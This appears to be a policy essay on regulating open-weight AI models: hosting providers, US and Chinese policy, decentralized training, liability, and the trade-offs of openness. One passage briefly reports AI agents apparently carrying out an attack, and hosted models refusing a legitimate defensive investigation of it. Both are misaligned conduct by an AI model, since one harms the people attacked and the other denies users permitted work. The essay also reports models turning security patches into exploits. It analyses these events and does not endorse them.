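After a model is published, a government can still control the companies that make it convenient to use. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that anyone with servers can offer an open model to customers, and that providers range from Microsoft and Amazon to specialists such as Together AI. An order to these companies could affect many users. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* reports that on 25 August open models handled 54 percent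 of the text passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects software developers to many models. But customers could move to a foreign provider or run the model themselves. Officials would also have to decide how to treat an American start-up's improved version of a Chinese model, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

By mid-October the United States had no general ban on Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes procurement bans and technical defences against copying. The New York Times had reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Such bans keep a model out of government offices and some companies, but don't protect those companies from attackers who use it. In late September and early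 October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the hackers used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Only Beijing can reliably stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and so far it has encouraged open models. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize the chance to promote open source. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests, however, that limits may now be necessary, and the House committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Chinese officials restricted access to protect their own technology or security, they would also remove the fastest followers that could undermine an American pacing law.

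### How separate sites train one model

Computers in an ordinary training run exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections. Over a typical home connection, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Decentralized training avoids most of this delay by having sites communicate less often and send less data.

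1. Each site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. It trains its copy alone for many steps. Researchers using DiLoCo, a well-known method, went up to 500 steps with little loss of quality.
3. It calculates how far each parameter has moved from the starting copy.
4. It compresses this update by rounding the numbers and leaving out small changes, which it can save for a later round.
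5. The sites exchange their updates, average them, apply the average to the shared model and start again.

Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained its 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 in this way. The sites trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so adding sites wastes some computation. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

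Large companies also link several of their own data centres to train one model, as Google did for Gemini. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains that this lets them draw electricity from several regions. Such a run has an obvious owner, so a pacing law can treat it like any other training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes it from community training over the internet, which has no central point of control.

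### How close are these networks to the frontier?

The largest training runs over the internet that Epoch AI found in December 2025 were INTELLECT-1, Nous Research's Consilience 40B, and an 8-billion-parameter model by Pluralis Research. Each used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. In 2026, Covenant AI's network trained a 72-billion-parameter model. If that model was trained on about as much text as INTELLECT-1, it used roughly 4 × 10^23 operations, or 4 percent of the EU's threshold. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 418* that researchers at China Mobile and the start-up Zero Gravity Labs have developed a decentralized training method for models of more than 100 billion parameters.

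Experts disagree about whether slow connections rule out anything much bigger. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* thinks a network of ordinary computers could almost never train a frontier model, though several small data centres might. Epoch AI thinks frontier-sized runs are technically feasible over the internet, but doubts that decentralized networks can gather enough chips. The networks' largest runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends held, the networks would need five and a half years to catch up, so Epoch AI doesn't expect them to do so this decade.

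They could reach legal thresholds much sooner. If they grew 20-fold a year from 6 × 10^23 operations, they would pass the EU's threshold in about a year and California's in less than two, though growth may well slow before then. A network as powerful as the largest volunteer computing project so far could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

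A richer developer might also split up a training run to avoid detection. Rahman concludes that this could undermine laws that rely on detecting large clusters, and recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed.

### Who would answer for a shared run?

The EU and California count the computation that went into a model, wherever the machines stood, so counting it is easy in principle. The American rule on foreign data centres goes further and adds up the capacity of linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these include digitally linked sites that share resources or balance their workloads as a unified whole. A pacing law could borrow this wording so that a developer would gain nothing by splitting a training run among many buildings.

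Finding someone responsible is harder. If a thousand participants contribute equally to a run of 10^26 operations, each performs 10^23, far below any threshold. They might not possess the model either, since Pluralis splits it so that each machine holds only a part. New York's clause on people acting in concert could cover them as a group, but a court would hesitate to punish a student who lent a graphics card for a weekend.

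In practice, most of these runs have an organizer. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis and Covenant AI are companies with investors and staff, and they choose the design and the data and write the software. California's law also covers whoever initiates the training of a frontier model. That description would fit an organizer well if the courts accepted that computing power from other people's machines counts towards the organizer's total.

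A network could later replace its organizer with software that assigns work and pays contributors automatically. American courts have dealt with similar arrangements in finance. In 2023 a federal court held Ooki DAO, a trading platform run by its users' votes, liable as an association, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website closed. Nobody had appeared in court to defend it. The following year an appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain programs behind Tornado Cash, a service for hiding cryptocurrency payments, because nobody could own or change them. A state could still act against large contributors and the cloud companies that rent them chips, and a network would probably need some large contributors to get near the frontier.

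### Should the law cover open models at all?

Even if a government could stop publication, it might not want to, because open models let small companies compete without depending on a handful of suppliers. In July 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders surveyed used open models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft and others made the same argument in a separate letter, although many of its signatories have a business interest in open models.

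Users can also study an open model, adapt it and keep their data on their own machines, and no company can withdraw it from them. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. When Hugging Face tried to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, the hosted models it used blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open model on its own machines instead. Hugging Face's chief executive says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated because criminals change tactics within a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast.

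Epoch AI's tests give some support to Papadatos. In October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A defender with the same model gains little from it if users still have to wait for the update.

The benefits of open-weight models come mostly from those somewhat behind the frontier, so a law could keep many of those benefits by testing every open model but blocking only those with specified dangerous capabilities. As ordinary models gained those capabilities, the law would leave a growing number of useful models available only through a few closed companies. A government could reduce this problem by giving hospitals, researchers and small companies protected access to the blocked models, though they would still need a supplier's permission.

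The Manhattan Institute proposes giving developers antitrust protection for cooperating on security if they regularly publish capable open models that independent testers have cleared. That would reduce the power of a cartel of leading developers. It would also give foreign developers a better starting point for their own models, and so shorten any lead the United States hoped to use to proceed more cautiously.

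### Which developers are within reach?

A state can already reach domestic publishers, hosting sites, cloud companies and organizers of decentralized training runs. Most of them have offices and money to lose. The main legal uncertainty in the United States is whether courts would let officials block publication.

A state's law can only partly reach foreign publishers. Chip controls can delay their training if other chipmaking countries cooperate, but the publishers' own governments decide whether they may release the resulting models. No government can recover copies already on private machines or supervise everyone who modifies them at home.

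Decentralized networks are a smaller problem than foreign publishers for now because the networks remain far behind. A pacing law can probably remain effective for several years despite them if it covers the organizers and large contributors. It wouldn't remain effective for nearly as long if it didn't bind a publisher four to seven months behind the leaders. Without Beijing's help, a government that wanted a longer slowdown would have to accept Chinese developers taking the lead or slow its own developers only slightly.
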